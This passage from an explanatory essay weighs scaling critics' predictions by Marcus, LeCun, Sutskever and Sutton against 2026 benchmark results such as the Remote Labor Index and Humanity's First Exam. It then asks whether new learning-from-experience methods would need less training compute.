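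Dupoux and colleagues list early research on models that adapt while in use, for example by training briefly on the problem at hand or retrieving useful information. They consider these efforts isolated and say that no system yet decides for itself what to learn, when and how. Their paper proposes a design for such a system but reports no experiments with it.

### The critics' predictions and the results of 2026

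Marcus wrote in 2025 that longer reasoning was unlikely to work well on open-ended problems, because developers can produce large amounts of checked training data only in fields such as mathematics and programming. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced that October, is a fairly direct test of this. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

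This is strong evidence against Marcus's prediction. It is much weaker evidence for the value of larger training runs, because the largest known runs only about doubled in size between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Better training methods, tools and longer reasoning probably contributed more to the improvement. Freelance projects also come with a complete brief, so the index barely tests whether a system could learn a job over several months, which is the ability Sutton and Sutskever care about most.

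Some other predictions failed sooner. The forum post asked why language models had not produced one correct new idea in any field, and expressed doubt that a millionfold increase in scale would change this. Within a year, models were solving open problems in mathematics. Patel's sceptic had estimated from scaling curves that an AI would need 1e35 FLOP of training to write a scientific paper, 500,000 times the 2e29 forecast. The models that solved those problems were probably trained with around 1e27 FLOP. The estimate assumed that ability would come from pretraining alone, so it left out the effect of reinforcement learning and reasoning.

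Critics of scaling have a stronger argument about reliability. In 2022 Marcus pointed to a test of implied meaning, in which a model has to understand that "I wore gloves" means "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6 per cent, and size made little difference to most models' scores. Marcus thought a ceiling of 80 per cent on even one important task like this could defeat the case for scaling.

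*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests a broader range of simple abilities. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, so they were unreliable on about one question in seven.

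Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This fits LeCun's claim that models trained mainly on language understand the physical world poorly, although it does not show that his own method would do better. The inconsistency between variants is also consistent with Sutskever's account of poor generalisation. But the questions were chosen because models had failed them, so the results make models in general look worse than they are.

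Sutskever's prediction that progress will peter out has not come true so far. Time horizons were still rising quickly in November 2026, but his range runs to 2045, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

### Would a new method need less compute?

Many supporters of scaling reply that the missing abilities will appear as models grow. The believer in Patel's dialogue notes that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so enlarging an existing design seems to have made a great difference. The same evidence also suggests that design matters, because rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they get larger. The history of AI partly supports the believer, since later models have acquired many abilities that sceptics once listed as missing. But a larger model whose parameters stay fixed after training still learns from its work only through its context,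 a limitation that scale could make less important without removing.

Another reply is that developers will scale up any new method that works. Sutton agrees. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which many people cite in defence of large language models, argued that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. He thinks that learning from experience will scale better than learning from text, because experience does not run out. He therefore objects to pretraining on human writing but would favour a large training run devoted to learning from experience.

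Sutskever distinguishes the compute needed to find an idea from the compute needed to exploit it. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs, and the experiments that introduced the Transformer used no more than 64. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, and he considered its compute sufficient to prove its ideas. But he said that much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best possible system, especially when competitors use the same approach. Patel pointed out that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales.

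The plan of Dupoux and colleagues could need more compute than the forecast run. They want to imitate evolution as well as childhood, by simulating a learner's whole life, measuring how well it did, and adjusting its starting design. They expect this to take millions of simulated lives. If one life takes 1e24 FLOP, a million would take 1e30, five times the forecast run. They suggest starting with simpler learners and environments, which would reduce the compute needed, but they name computing efficiency as one of the main obstacles.

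An AI that learned efficiently might not need one huge training run, because it could learn while it worked. Sutskever imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, and Patel added that many copies could pool what they learn. Ten million copies, each running at 1e15 FLOP/s, would together use 2e29 FLOP in less than eight months. The copies would need about as many chips as the forecast run, but customers would be paying for their work while the system learned.
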